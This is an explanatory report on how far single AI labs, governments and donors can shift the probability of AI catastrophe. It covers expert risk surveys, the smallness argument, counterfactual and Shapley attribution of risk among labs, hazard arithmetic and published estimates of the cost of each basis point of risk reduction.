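# How much single labs, governments and coalitions can shift the probability of AI catastrophe

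## The question, and the argument that one actor's effect is small

In this report, an AI catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, caused by artificial intelligence. People who take the possibility seriously disagree about how probable it is and how much one donor, company or government can change that probability. A philanthropist who pays for some safety research might hope to lower it by one in a million. Some forecasters think that a single decision by a powerful state or a frontier lab (a company developing AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) could change it by many percentage points. Even five points would be 50,000 times the donor's effect. These larger estimates come from a small number of people, many of whom assume that the overall risk is high to begin with.

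The gap affects how much risk an actor should be willing to take. Altruists often justify long-odds bets by arguing that their own contribution is tiny compared with the world's total. Most donors can reasonably believe this about themselves, but it is much less clear that a frontier lab or a government can.

Changes this small can be measured in basis points or microprobabilities. A basis point, a term from finance, is one hundredth of a percentage point. A microprobability, or microdoom, is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of catastrophe, so 100 of them make a basis point. A research programme that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.97% reduces it by three basis points, or 300 microprobabilities. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, reducing the risk by one microprobability saves about 8,000 lives in expectation (the number of deaths multiplied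 by the change in their probability). Donors in this field often compare grants by the cost of reducing the risk by one basis point.

### How high people put the overall risk

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, but called the risk from present models low (Common Dreams). Other insiders give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, estimates about 50%, with no stated time limit. According to the same essay, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimates 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from effectively zero to 99.9%, the highest from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy,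 and warns that some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean permanent disempowerment.

Groups mostly give lower estimates than the best-known individuals, but their estimates depend heavily on who is in the group and exactly what they are asked. The most familiar figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question close to the definition of catastrophe above. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted that question for an audience at Harvard, and the typical answer was ten times as high. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience being self-selected and partly to the new wording, which added the word "unimpeded" to describe AI progress.

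Two newer panels used lower thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity, with separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected anonymous estimates from 272 experts over three rounds, in which the experts could see each other's reasons and revise their estimates. For an older comparison, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) discusses a forecasting tournament that the institute began in 2022 with 169 participants.

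| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no end date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
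| Tournament participants, 2022 | Extinction through AI by 2100 | Highest group median 4.75%; individuals in nearly every group from 0% to about 75% | Shendruk |
| AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within a five-year period, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, within five years | Above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk; 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities | Saeri and colleagues |

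The last row looks alarming beside the others mainly because its threshold is much lower. A very bad hurricane season can cause $100 billion in losses, so the 21.5% is not a five-year probability of extinction. The 2026 forecasts of mass death are closer to forecasts of AI catastrophe, but they include disasters that most of humanity survives and exclude a loss of control in which few people die.

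Some critics reject such estimates altogether. Shendruk calls one "a hunch with a percent sign" and quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters of extinction "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions presupposed an existential threat. The survey's lead researcher later replied, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, that people underrate its methods because of misunderstandings. The wording of questions does seem to matter. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers the open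 question "What worries you most about AI?", the long-term existential threat was not what preoccupied them. But an open question like that shows what is on researchers' minds, and someone who worries most about surveillance could still put the chance of extinction at 5%.

The critics are right that none of these figures is based on a record of past AI catastrophes, and averaging many guesses does not supply that evidence. For the same reason, an estimate near zero is as unsupported as one of 50%. The figures are poor measurements, but they are still useful for checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent, and one such check matters for what follows.

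### What the baseline allows

No actor can reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the total risk. Someone who puts that risk at 3% cannot consistently believe that one lab's restraint would cut it by ten percentage points. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, even an actor that could eliminate the risk would remove only ten basis points, or 1,000 microprobabilities. Williams's estimate of 70% leaves room for one agreement to remove fifty percentage points. A reader who doesn't think the risk is very large therefore has to reject any claim of a very large reduction, however careful the reasoning behind it.

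A low baseline leaves more room for one actor to raise the risk than to lower it, but it also limits how likely a large increase can be. An estimate of the overall risk is an average across what labs and states might do, weighted by how likely each action is. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1% and believes that a reckless launch by one company would raise it to 50% must think the launch has at most a 2% chance of happening, because a higher chance would push the average above 1%. A sceptic about the overall risk can therefore accept that a company is able to do terrible harm, as long as they think it is very unlikely to do so.

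In the 2026 forecasts, the median expert put the probability of mass death by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. That eight-point gap gives a rough scale for judging one actor's effect, because it separates two courses for the technology as a whole, and no lab or government chooses between them alone. An expert who held those numbers and also credited one company with a ten-point effect would need to explain why that effect is larger than the gap.

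### The smallness argument

Most people are rightly cautious with their own money, because a second house improves a life less than the first. The smallness argument, which has four steps, is meant to show that an altruist need not be as cautious when doing good.

1. Good in the world has diminishing value, so that each further unit counts for less than the one before. (Such a valuation is called concave.) With charitable money this happens because donors fund the best opportunities first.
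2. One altruist adds very little to the world's total.
3. Over so short a stretch the curve is nearly a straight line, much as a builder laying a floor can ignore the curvature of the Earth.
4. On a straight line a gamble is worth its average result. The altruist should therefore rank options by expected value alone, however widely the outcomes are spread. This attitude is risk neutrality.

Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument in *Salary or startup?*, a January 2012 article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In the American data he used, venture-backed founding teams made $9.2 million on average, but two thirds of the companies left their founders with shares worth less than $1 million. Someone with ordinary risk aversion would value that prospect at less than a tenth of its average. Shulman argued that this discount disappears for money the founder means to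 give away. A tenth Ferrari adds little to its owner's life, but a tenth vaccine still protects another child, so a donor can often treat giving $1,000 for sure as no better than a one-in-ten chance of giving $10,000. Shulman added that this holds only if the gifts don't become huge relative to the cause.

Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, argued that donors to large charities that can readily expand should be roughly risk-neutral, but donors to a small new charity with few other backers should be cautious, because its first money decides whether it survives (Tomasik 2013). He also guessed that a billion dollars from a single very rich donor would do about 300 to 500 times as much good as a million, whereas constant returns would make it a thousand times as much. This guess suggests that the third step can fail for a donor just because they give so much money.

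Christiano (2013), in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, put the argument plainly: "my own investment is minuscule compared to an entire world full of philanthropists". He offered this as a knee-jerk response and then rejected it, because investors hold much the same assets. When one altruist's portfolio loses a tenth of its value, other donors' portfolios tend to lose a tenth too, so charities run short of money just when this altruist has less to give. Tomasik illustrates the point with a charity that does one unit of good per dollar on its first $100 million and 0.9 on every dollar after that. No ordinary donor can move the charity's budget across that line, but a stock-market crash can push it below, and each dollar then does more good just when every donor has fewer to give. Christiano still favoured risky investments, because shares have paid enough to compensate even a fairly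 cautious altruist for the risk.

*Against much financial risk tolerance*, a later post on the same forum, generalizes this. It argues that being a small actor among many justifies taking more risk only if the others face different risks, and usually they don't, at least not fully. A commenter replied that share prices are only weakly tied to the opportunities for doing good, so philanthropists can still take more risk than ordinary investors. The two disagree about how strong the correlation is, but neither thinks that being small is enough by itself to justify more risk.

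### When the bettor is an AI developer

The arguments above concern salaries, shares and charity budgets. A different case is a lab that must decide whether to begin recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, treats this as a game between two parties who face the same choice, and argues that there is not yet even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. If catastrophe is one of them, the second step of the smallness argument fails, because the lab's decision puts the whole total at risk.

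An invented example shows the difference this makes. Suppose careful development leads to a world worth 100 units of good, while a faster route has a 90% chance of 120 units and a 10% chance of nothing. The faster route averages 108, so a risk-neutral developer takes it. Now suppose every unit above 100 counts for only half. The good outcome on the faster route is then worth 110, the average drops to 99, and the careful route is better. This small change in how outcomes are valued reverses the developer's decision, but it would make no noticeable difference to a donor choosing between two vaccine programmes.

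The risks are also more correlated in AI than in startups. A failed startup loses its backers' money but leaves other founders' gains intact, so it can make sense for a thousand altruists to each take a separate gamble. An AI catastrophe caused by one altruist would wipe out the gains of all the others. The risk also falls most heavily on people other than those taking it. Saeri's panel gave developers and governments the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks and judged users and the general public the most vulnerable to them. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told MIT Sloan that competition leaves labs and governments with limited incentives to slow down.

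A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 warned that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its rush towards superintelligence (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*). Christiano now says there is a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

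Even for a small donor, the argument is weaker than it looks if the cause is preventing catastrophe. Someone who pays for vaccines will almost certainly make a small difference, while someone who lowers the risk of extinction by one microprobability (one in a million) will almost certainly make none, but has a one-in-a-million chance of making an immense one. The second donor's effect is small on average, but the argument's third step requires it to be small in every outcome. Formal tests of the argument have to distinguish between the two.

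A lab's effect on the risk depends on how others respond, so it may be small whatever the lab's share of the total. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If a lab holds back and a rival that doesn't takes its place, the risk may barely change, so that a company with billions of dollars' worth of computing power has about as much effect as a modest donor. If its rivals slow down too, or if the leader's choices determine how everyone builds the first really dangerous systems, the change could be very large.

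## How one actor's effect on the risk is defined and calculated

The counterfactual effect of an action is the probability of catastrophe if the actor takes it, minus the probability if the actor does something else. Both probabilities take into account how everyone else would respond. If the risk is 12% when a company releases a model and 11% when it holds the model back, the release raises the risk by one percentage point, or 100 basis points.

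Nobody can observe both the world where an actor takes an action and the world where it doesn't, so anyone estimating the actor's effect has to make assumptions about the unobserved world. They have to choose what the actor does instead, how others react, and the date from which to count the effect. Two people who agree about every danger of AI can still disagree about one lab's effect because they made these choices differently.

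### What the actor does instead

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, starts from a common definition of an agent's impact as the value of the world minus the value of the world without that agent. A company can rarely choose to disappear, but its managers could delay a release, spend more on safety or cut research by half, and its calculated impact depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three racing labs with a total risk of 75%. One lab lowers that risk by 7 percentage points if it cuts research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, and by 18 points if it nearly stops.

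The choice of alternative can also determine whether an actor appears to raise or lower the risk. In Gan's model, part of the danger accrues for every month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, and part comes from training a stronger one. A lab that slows down and uses the extra months for safety research reaches each later stage better prepared. If those months add no safety knowledge, slowing down raises the risk because the world is exposed to a dangerous system for longer.

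Companies face the same choice when they assess a new model. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines for measuring the extra risk, including the world at an earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. If a rival already sells a model that is just as useful to someone building a biological weapon, the new model adds almost nothing relative to the rival's, though it may add a great deal relative to 2023. GovAI points out that relative comparisons have the advantage of being possible even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. But if every company uses its competitors as the baseline, two of them can take turns releasing slightly more dangerous models, and the total risk will keep rising even though each release adds little to the risk from what the other already sells.

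### How others respond

Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely. The first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual effect is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway, even though the ten together cause all the harm.

People also disagree about whether a safety-minded AI company does good by existing, because the answer depends on what would have happened without it. If its investors would otherwise have put their billions into a company that cared less about safety, it diverts money from a worse use and probably lowers the risk. If there would have been no other serious competitor to invest in, it has added one and may have raised the risk, even though its own conduct is the same in both cases. Rivals' reactions to restraint are just as uncertain. In Gan's model, they can slow down or speed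 up, depending on how large the commercial prize is.

### When the counting starts and stops

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) raises the possibility that the AI safety community has done more harm than good. Members of the overlapping rationalist community helped to create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators. The community may have raised the risk if its effect is measured from before those companies existed. But paying for one more safety researcher could still lower the risk from today's level, because AI has already attracted that attention. A donor deciding on a grant should measure its effect from today, since the grant can't change whether OpenAI was founded.

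An actor's calculated effect also depends on the end date. A lab that postpones a dangerous system from 2029 to 2031 removes all of that system's contribution to the risk "by 2030" without making the system any safer. Gan counts danger only during the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts at almost all mental work. This assumes that the danger ends with the period, for instance because an AI still under control can help align its successors. Anyone who expects the danger to continue should give less credit for getting through the period safely.

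### Adding up several sources of danger

Suppose two labs would each have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe if they were the only lab in the world. Together they can't have a 120% chance. The usual solution is to add hazards instead of probabilities. A hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Added up over time, it gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

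P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

Humanity avoids catastrophe only if it survives every source of danger. When the sources are independent, the chances of surviving each one multiply, which means that their cumulative hazards add:

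P = 1 − e^(−(H1 + H2 + ...)).

With the two labs above, the chance of survival is 40% × 40% = 16%, so the total risk is 84%. Medical statisticians add hazards in the same way for patients who could die of several causes, as in *Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality*.

The next calculation assumes three equal labs and a total risk of 75%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used that figure in a worked example of AI development at full speed. It is a judgment rather than a measurement, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range. A 75% risk leaves a one-in-four chance of survival, so the cumulative hazard is ln 4, about 1.386, and each lab contributes 0.462. The calculation then assumes that the labs become perfectly safe one after another and nothing else changes.

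| Labs still dangerous | Cumulative hazard | Risk of catastrophe | Reduction from the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.386 | 75.0% | – |
| 2 | 0.924 | 60.3% | 14.7 points |
| 1 | 0.462 | 37.0% | 23.3 points |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 37.0 points |

The labs are identical, yet making one of them safe is worth about 15, 23 or 37 points, depending on how many of the others are already safe. The formula shows why. Removing one lab's hazard lowers the risk by

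e^(−H of the others) × (1 − e^(−H of this lab)).

The first factor is the chance that the other labs don't cause a catastrophe, and the second is the chance that this lab would cause one by itself. If both rivals are still dangerous, the product is 0.40 × 0.37, or about 15 percentage points. In the other 60% of cases, the rivals cause a catastrophe whether or not this lab is careful.

The order matters less when the total risk is lower. At a total risk of 25%, the lower figure Gan uses, the three steps are worth about 7.5, 8.3 and 9.1 points. At 3%, each is worth about one point. So it is fairly easy to talk about a lab's share of the risk if the total is small, and hardest for the forecasters with the largest estimates.

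The calculation also assumes that the labs' dangers are independent. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* states that, in medical studies, one cause's hazard can be read as the risk in a world without the other causes only if the causes are independent, an assumption that is often unreasonable. Independence is doubtful for AI labs too, because they use similar methods, hire each other's staff and read the same research. If all three labs are about to build a system with the same fatal flaw, making one of them safe may barely reduce the risk.

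Removing a lab's hazard is also different from removing the lab. Suppose the first lab closes, and its staff, customers and investors move to its two rivals. If each rival's cumulative hazard rises by half, from 0.462 to 0.693, the total is still ln 4 and the closure has no effect on the risk. If each rises to 0.8, the risk goes up to about 80%. But if the closure alarms the rivals and each cuts its hazard by a third, the risk falls to 46%, almost twice the improvement shown in the table for the first lab. These responses are invented, but they show that rivals' reactions can matter more than the lab's own hazard.

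### Dividing the risk among the labs

Averaging a lab's effect over all the orders in which the labs could become safe gives a single number for that lab. Three labs have six possible orders, and each lab comes first in two, second in two and third in two, so each lab's effect is the average of 14.7, 23.3 and 37.0, which is 25 points. This average is called the Shapley value, and it comes from the mathematics of how groups divide what they produce together.

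Sempere argues for the Shapley value because the actors' shares always add up to the total effect, which counterfactual effects often don't. In the three-lab example, each lab acting alone can remove 14.7 points, so the three effects add up to only 44 of the 75 points. The sum can also be too large. In Sempere's example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each and can either fund a $2,000 project together, worth 15 units of good, or each fund a separate project worth 10. If they fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual effect of 15 units, for a sum of 30, because the project would fail if either one withdrew. Two donors who each try to maximize their own counterfactual effect therefore choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so donors who maximize those choose the separate projects.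 The Shapley value also assigns a tenth of the damage to each of the ten people who released GPT-2.

But suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. If she counts only her 7.5-unit share of the joint project, she will choose her own and produce 5 fewer units. Defenders of the Shapley value reply that this misapplies it, because Bob's gift is now fixed, Alice is the only player left, and her value for completing the project is the whole 15. That seems right, but with one player left the Shapley value is the same as the counterfactual effect. The two methods differ only while several people's choices are still open. Frontier labs' choices usually are, so the division of responsibility matters for an agreement among them even when it doesn't determine what any one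 lab should do.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. In an example about chronic cough in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, smoking accounts for 41.2% of cases, and smoking and workplace dust together account for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets only the remaining 10 points, but it may get more if it is counted first. When researchers calculate each cause separately, the shares can add up to more than 100%. Ferguson and O’Connell (2024), in *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package*, describe software that averages over the orders so that the shares add up to the joint total. They also warn that earlier programs gave biased answers when one cause acts through another, as when smoking damages the heart by raising blood pressure. The same complication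 arises when one lab's example makes its rivals more reckless.

In Gan's model of AI, the share of the risk reduction credited to each cause depends on the order in which the causes are removed. Slowing the race to the speed the labs would choose jointly removes most of the risk. Ending the contest for commercial leadership accounts for 91% of that reduction if the contest is the first cause removed and 39% if it is the second, with an average of 65%. All three figures assume the 75% risk.

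The phrase "this lab's share of the risk" therefore has no single meaning. In the three-lab example, one lab can lower the risk by 15 points while its rivals carry on, or by 37 once they are safe. Dividing responsibility equally assigns each lab 25 points. A lab deciding whether to act alone needs the 15-point figure. Being responsible for a third of the danger does not mean that its restraint would lower the risk by 25 points.

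### When one careful lab is enough, and when one careless lab is

The hazard formula is only one way to combine individual efforts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compared three rules for goods that a whole community shares. The amount available to everyone can depend on the sum of individual efforts, on the smallest effort (the weakest link) or on the largest (the best shot). *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) illustrates these rules with the defence of a city, which can depend on the total work of everyone building the wall, on the worst builder if attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, or on the best builder if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

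Some AI dangers follow the first rule. Humanity might lose control gradually, as thousands of organisations each hand a few more decisions to machines. Safety knowledge can also grow through many modest contributions. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, put the joint development of safety-assessment standards in this group. In these cases one actor's care always makes some difference, but it determines the whole outcome only if nobody else contributes. The smallness argument fits these cases best.

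The weakest-link rule fits dangers that need only one failure, such as an AI system escaping control or someone stealing a copy of a dangerous model. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with disease control, because an outbreak in one place can spread everywhere. If all the other labs are careful, one lab's care determines whether the catastrophe happens, but it makes no difference while another lab is careless enough to cause the catastrophe anyway.

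*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives speed a similar role in a model of two competing firms. The danger depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed a slowly rising safety threshold. If the trailing firm pauses, the immediate danger doesn't change. The leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, but only until the other firm overtakes it.

A best-shot problem is one that a single success solves for everyone. As examples, Blomquist and colleagues suggest breakthroughs in robustness or in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. A lab that finds a reliable way to align powerful AI, and shares it, could remove most of the danger by itself. But if another lab has already shared an equally good method, the second discovery doesn't reduce the risk any further.

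To adapt the three-lab example to each rule, suppose again that the total risk is 75% and that the labs become careful (or, in the best-shot case, solve the problem) one at a time.

| How the labs' efforts combine | First lab | Second lab | Third lab | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hazards add up | 15 points | 23 points | 37 points | 25 points |
| One careless lab is enough for the full risk | 0 | 0 | 75 points | 25 points |
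| One success is enough to remove the risk | 75 points | 0 | 0 | 25 points |

The Shapley value is 25 points in every row, because the labs are identical and the total is the same. A lab therefore cannot tell from it whether acting first would accomplish nothing or remove the whole danger. Independent hazards fall between these two extremes, but closer to the weakest-link case, because each lab's care reduces the risk more when the others are careful too.

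These rules also affect how much care people choose to take. Hirshleifer concluded that a community comes closer to the ideal effort under the weakest-link rule than under best shot, where everyone can wait for somebody else to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in laboratory experiments. The weakest-link rule could still leave AI labs taking too little care. In Varian's analysis, nobody has a reason to do more than the weakest link, which is the participant with the least to gain from safety relative to its cost. Among AI labs, that could well be the one whose leaders don't believe the danger is real.

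Varian also shows that when participants' costs differ, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest participant. A new safety-minded lab has both effects, because it contributes research that others can use and is one more place where control could fail.

Varian notes that many systems mix the rules. AI safety probably does too. One lab may be enough to discover how to align a powerful model, but every lab that builds such a model then has to apply the method. A donor who pays for the discovery has a large effect only if the least willing lab adopts the method.

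### What evaluators can estimate in practice

Defining an actor's effect on the risk still leaves the task of estimating it. The charity evaluator SoGive commissioned NunoSempere's review to establish how much risk reduction a donor should demand for a given sum, and the review assesses ten ways of estimating that reduction. It lists randomised trials first, as an ideal, but they are impossible because nobody can create a set of worlds, fund a programme in half of them and count the catastrophes. The review calls Shapley values "even more impossible", since they require a separate world for each combination of actors, which means eight worlds for three actors and 1,024 for ten.

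A model can supply those counterfactual worlds only if its builder specifies them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses Shapley values to divide the change in cyber risk among four factors, which is possible because the model contains a number for every combination of them. Specifying the worlds is harder when the actors make their own choices. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the definition of a group's contribution leaves the behaviour of agents outside the group undefined. To calculate one lab's effect, a modeller therefore still has to specify how its rivals respond.

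Trials that measure intermediate results are less far-fetched. One could compare fellows who barely got into a research programme with applicants who barely missed out, or test whether lobbying gets laws passed. NunoSempere thinks such studies rarely work in practice, because the great majority of projects in the field have too small a sample.

The review recommends two methods without reservation. The first is to estimate intermediate outputs, such as research insights or contacts with policymakers, and adjust for their quality. The second is to run sanity checks that can settle a decision without an exact figure, such as whether the organisation does anything at all, whether another available project is strictly better, and whether the cost is absurdly high or low. NunoSempere gives a "maybe" to asking several people how they value projects relative to one another, accepts expert intuition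 in moderation, and rejects scoring rubrics because a project with twice the points need not do twice the good. The review gives a "not really" to copying other funders, partly because a good project may go unfunded if funders all defer to each other.

Estimating the reduction in risk directly also gets a "maybe". The evaluator lists the steps from a grant to its intended result and assigns a probability to each. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of getting a law passed, the law has a 30% chance of changing what labs do, and that change would lower the risk by half a percentage point. The expected reduction is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03 percentage points, or three basis points. Someone who is twice as optimistic about each of the three numbers gets 24 basis points. NunoSempere accepts that such estimates express personal beliefs and that the people making them may not trust the result.

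The review suggests approximating a Shapley value by reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that a result requires. This works for Alice and Bob, who were both indispensable, but it fails when the participants could replace one another, as Sempere had shown in 2019 with Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Each has a counterfactual effect of zero, so halving it still gives zero. The correction is reasonable for a grant that needs several partners to succeed, but it can't be used for a lab whose rivals would have built the same system.

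## How much risk reduction a dollar of philanthropy buys

Published estimates of the cost of reducing risk by one basis point range from under $2 million to more than $20 billion, and nobody has measured the actual cost. Most of the estimates cover existential risk from every source, including pandemics and nuclear war. The researcher Linch Zhang, whose 2021 figures are the most copied in later estimates, counted any event that would permanently destroy more than half of the future's potential value, which is a broader category than AI catastrophe.

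### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Part of the range arises because some people estimate what a basis point of risk reduction is worth, while others estimate what it costs. NunoSempere illustrates the difference with a pair of headphones worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to their owner in better mental health and extra work. Paying that much would be a mistake, because excellent headphones cost less than $500. Similarly, a basis point can be worth billions of dollars even if a donor can buy one for $100 million.

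The value of reducing extinction risk depends on whose lives one counts. A reduction of one basis point would save, in expectation, 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive. At $5,000 per life, roughly what the best global health charities need to save one, that is worth $4 billion. If future generations count too, the value soon exceeds any possible budget. The highest value in SoGive's *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* is £2.5 × 10^55, while all the money in the world is probably less than £10^14. Jones (2025) asks a similar question about whole societies in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would usually be justified.

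These values can show that preventing catastrophe deserves money, but they don't help a donor choose between two ways of preventing it. That choice depends on how much the next dollar given to each would reduce the risk.

The best-known high figure, $20 billion per basis point, has caused this kind of confusion. It comes from an 80,000 Hours interview in which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field (since renamed Coefficient Giving), mentioned an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved. A whole world is 10,000 basis points. But the estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, not work on AI, which Cotra thought was more cost-effective. Open Philanthropy also meant it as a cautious lower bound on how much good its money could do.

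A price for risk reduction also has to come with a time period. NunoSempere's own answers to Zhang in 2021 about what risk reduction is worth started at $99 billion for a single reduction of one basis point over a century, and at $16 trillion for a reduction of one basis point in every year of that century.

### Where the published prices come from

Zhang raised this question in November 2021 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Zhang was comfortable with funding projects at about $100 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk reduction, and leaned towards paying up to $300 million if the grant couldn't wait. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding, though research and seed funding might still be worthwhile. These thresholds reflect Zhang's willingness to pay. Zhang based them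 on an unnamed project that people had first rejected and then accepted within a few years, and adjusted for personal optimism and for how much money the movement might have later.

In September 2022 Zhang added a caveat, which SoGive reprints, that the numbers were "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust" and that there were more reasons to think the true cost was above the estimate than below it. Zhang also worried about information cascades, in which people copy one another's beliefs and then take the agreement as evidence.

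Other people in the thread gave their own figures for reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). One gave a "very rough gut estimate" of about $1 billion, and thought the movement was already funding better projects but couldn't easily expand them. Another, Khorton, took one basis point of the seven billion people alive, multiplied by $5,000 a life, and got $3.5 billion. Zach Stein-Perlman first thought of $50 million, then imagined taking that much away from good organisations in exchange for one basis point, and settled on $25 million if the money is well directed or $50 million for typical spending in the field.

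William Kiely deliberately worked backwards, using a method he called wrong, to convert a guess by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours into dollar figures. Todd had guessed that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants, do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health. Saving 800,000 lives through global health, at $4,250 each, would cost $3.4 billion. Dividing that by 10 and by 100 gives $340 million and $34 million.

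Simon Skade asked how much the risk would rise if the movement lost part of its money, which was then assumed to total $50 billion. Skade guessed that the risk over the next hundred years was 10% with all the money, 10.13% without the last $2 billion, and 17% with none. By these guesses, the last $2 billion reduces the risk by 13 basis points, at $154 million per basis point, compared with an average of $71 million per basis point for the whole fund. Skade's guesses are no better founded than the others, but they distinguish the cost of the next basis point from the average cost.

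The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made a deliberately cautious estimate in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce that risk by at least 1% of its value. Under these assumptions, $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a basis point, so each basis point costs at most $10 billion. They wrote that there was "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates.

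NunoSempere published three more figures in July 2026, some years after working them out. The lowest, $5.4 million, is a target price at which the field's whole budget ($3 billion to $15 billion) would eliminate existential risk, which NunoSempere put at 7% to 30%. Any project that costs less than this deserves enthusiastic funding. The highest, about $3 billion, is based on a hypothetical project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. A donor who pays more than that is probably wasting money. The middle estimate, $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, is for technical AI safety research and divides the cost of the research community by the risk it has removed.

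The most recent figure comes from Impact List, a website that ranks rich philanthropists by the good their donations do. In 2026 it used $1.2 million per microprobability for AI safety, or $120 million per basis point. The site's creator got its estimates mostly by having AI models synthesize existing research, much of it from effective altruism. In reply, a member of ALLFED, an organization that plans how to feed people after global disasters, cited papers with a median estimate of $2.5 million per microprobability for the three-billionth dollar spent on AI safety.

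| Dollars per basis point | Who and when | Method | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | NunoSempere, published 2026 | Whole budget divided by whole risk | Target price |
| $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | NunoSempere, published 2026 | Cost of the research community divided by its supposed effect | Guess |
| $25–50 million | Stein-Perlman, 2021 | Intuition about gaining and losing the money | Guess |
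| $34–340 million | Kiely, 2021 | Backwards from Todd's comparison with global health | Guess, in new units |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Zhang, 2021 | Intuition about fundable projects | Willingness to pay |
| $120 million | Impact List, 2026 | AI models' synthesis of earlier research | Guess |
| $154 million | Skade, 2021 | Risk if the movement lost $2 billion | Guess |
| $250 million | Papers quoted in reply to Impact List, about 2021 | Model of the three-billionth dollar | Guess |
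| About $1 billion | Another answer to Zhang, 2021 | Intuition | Guess |
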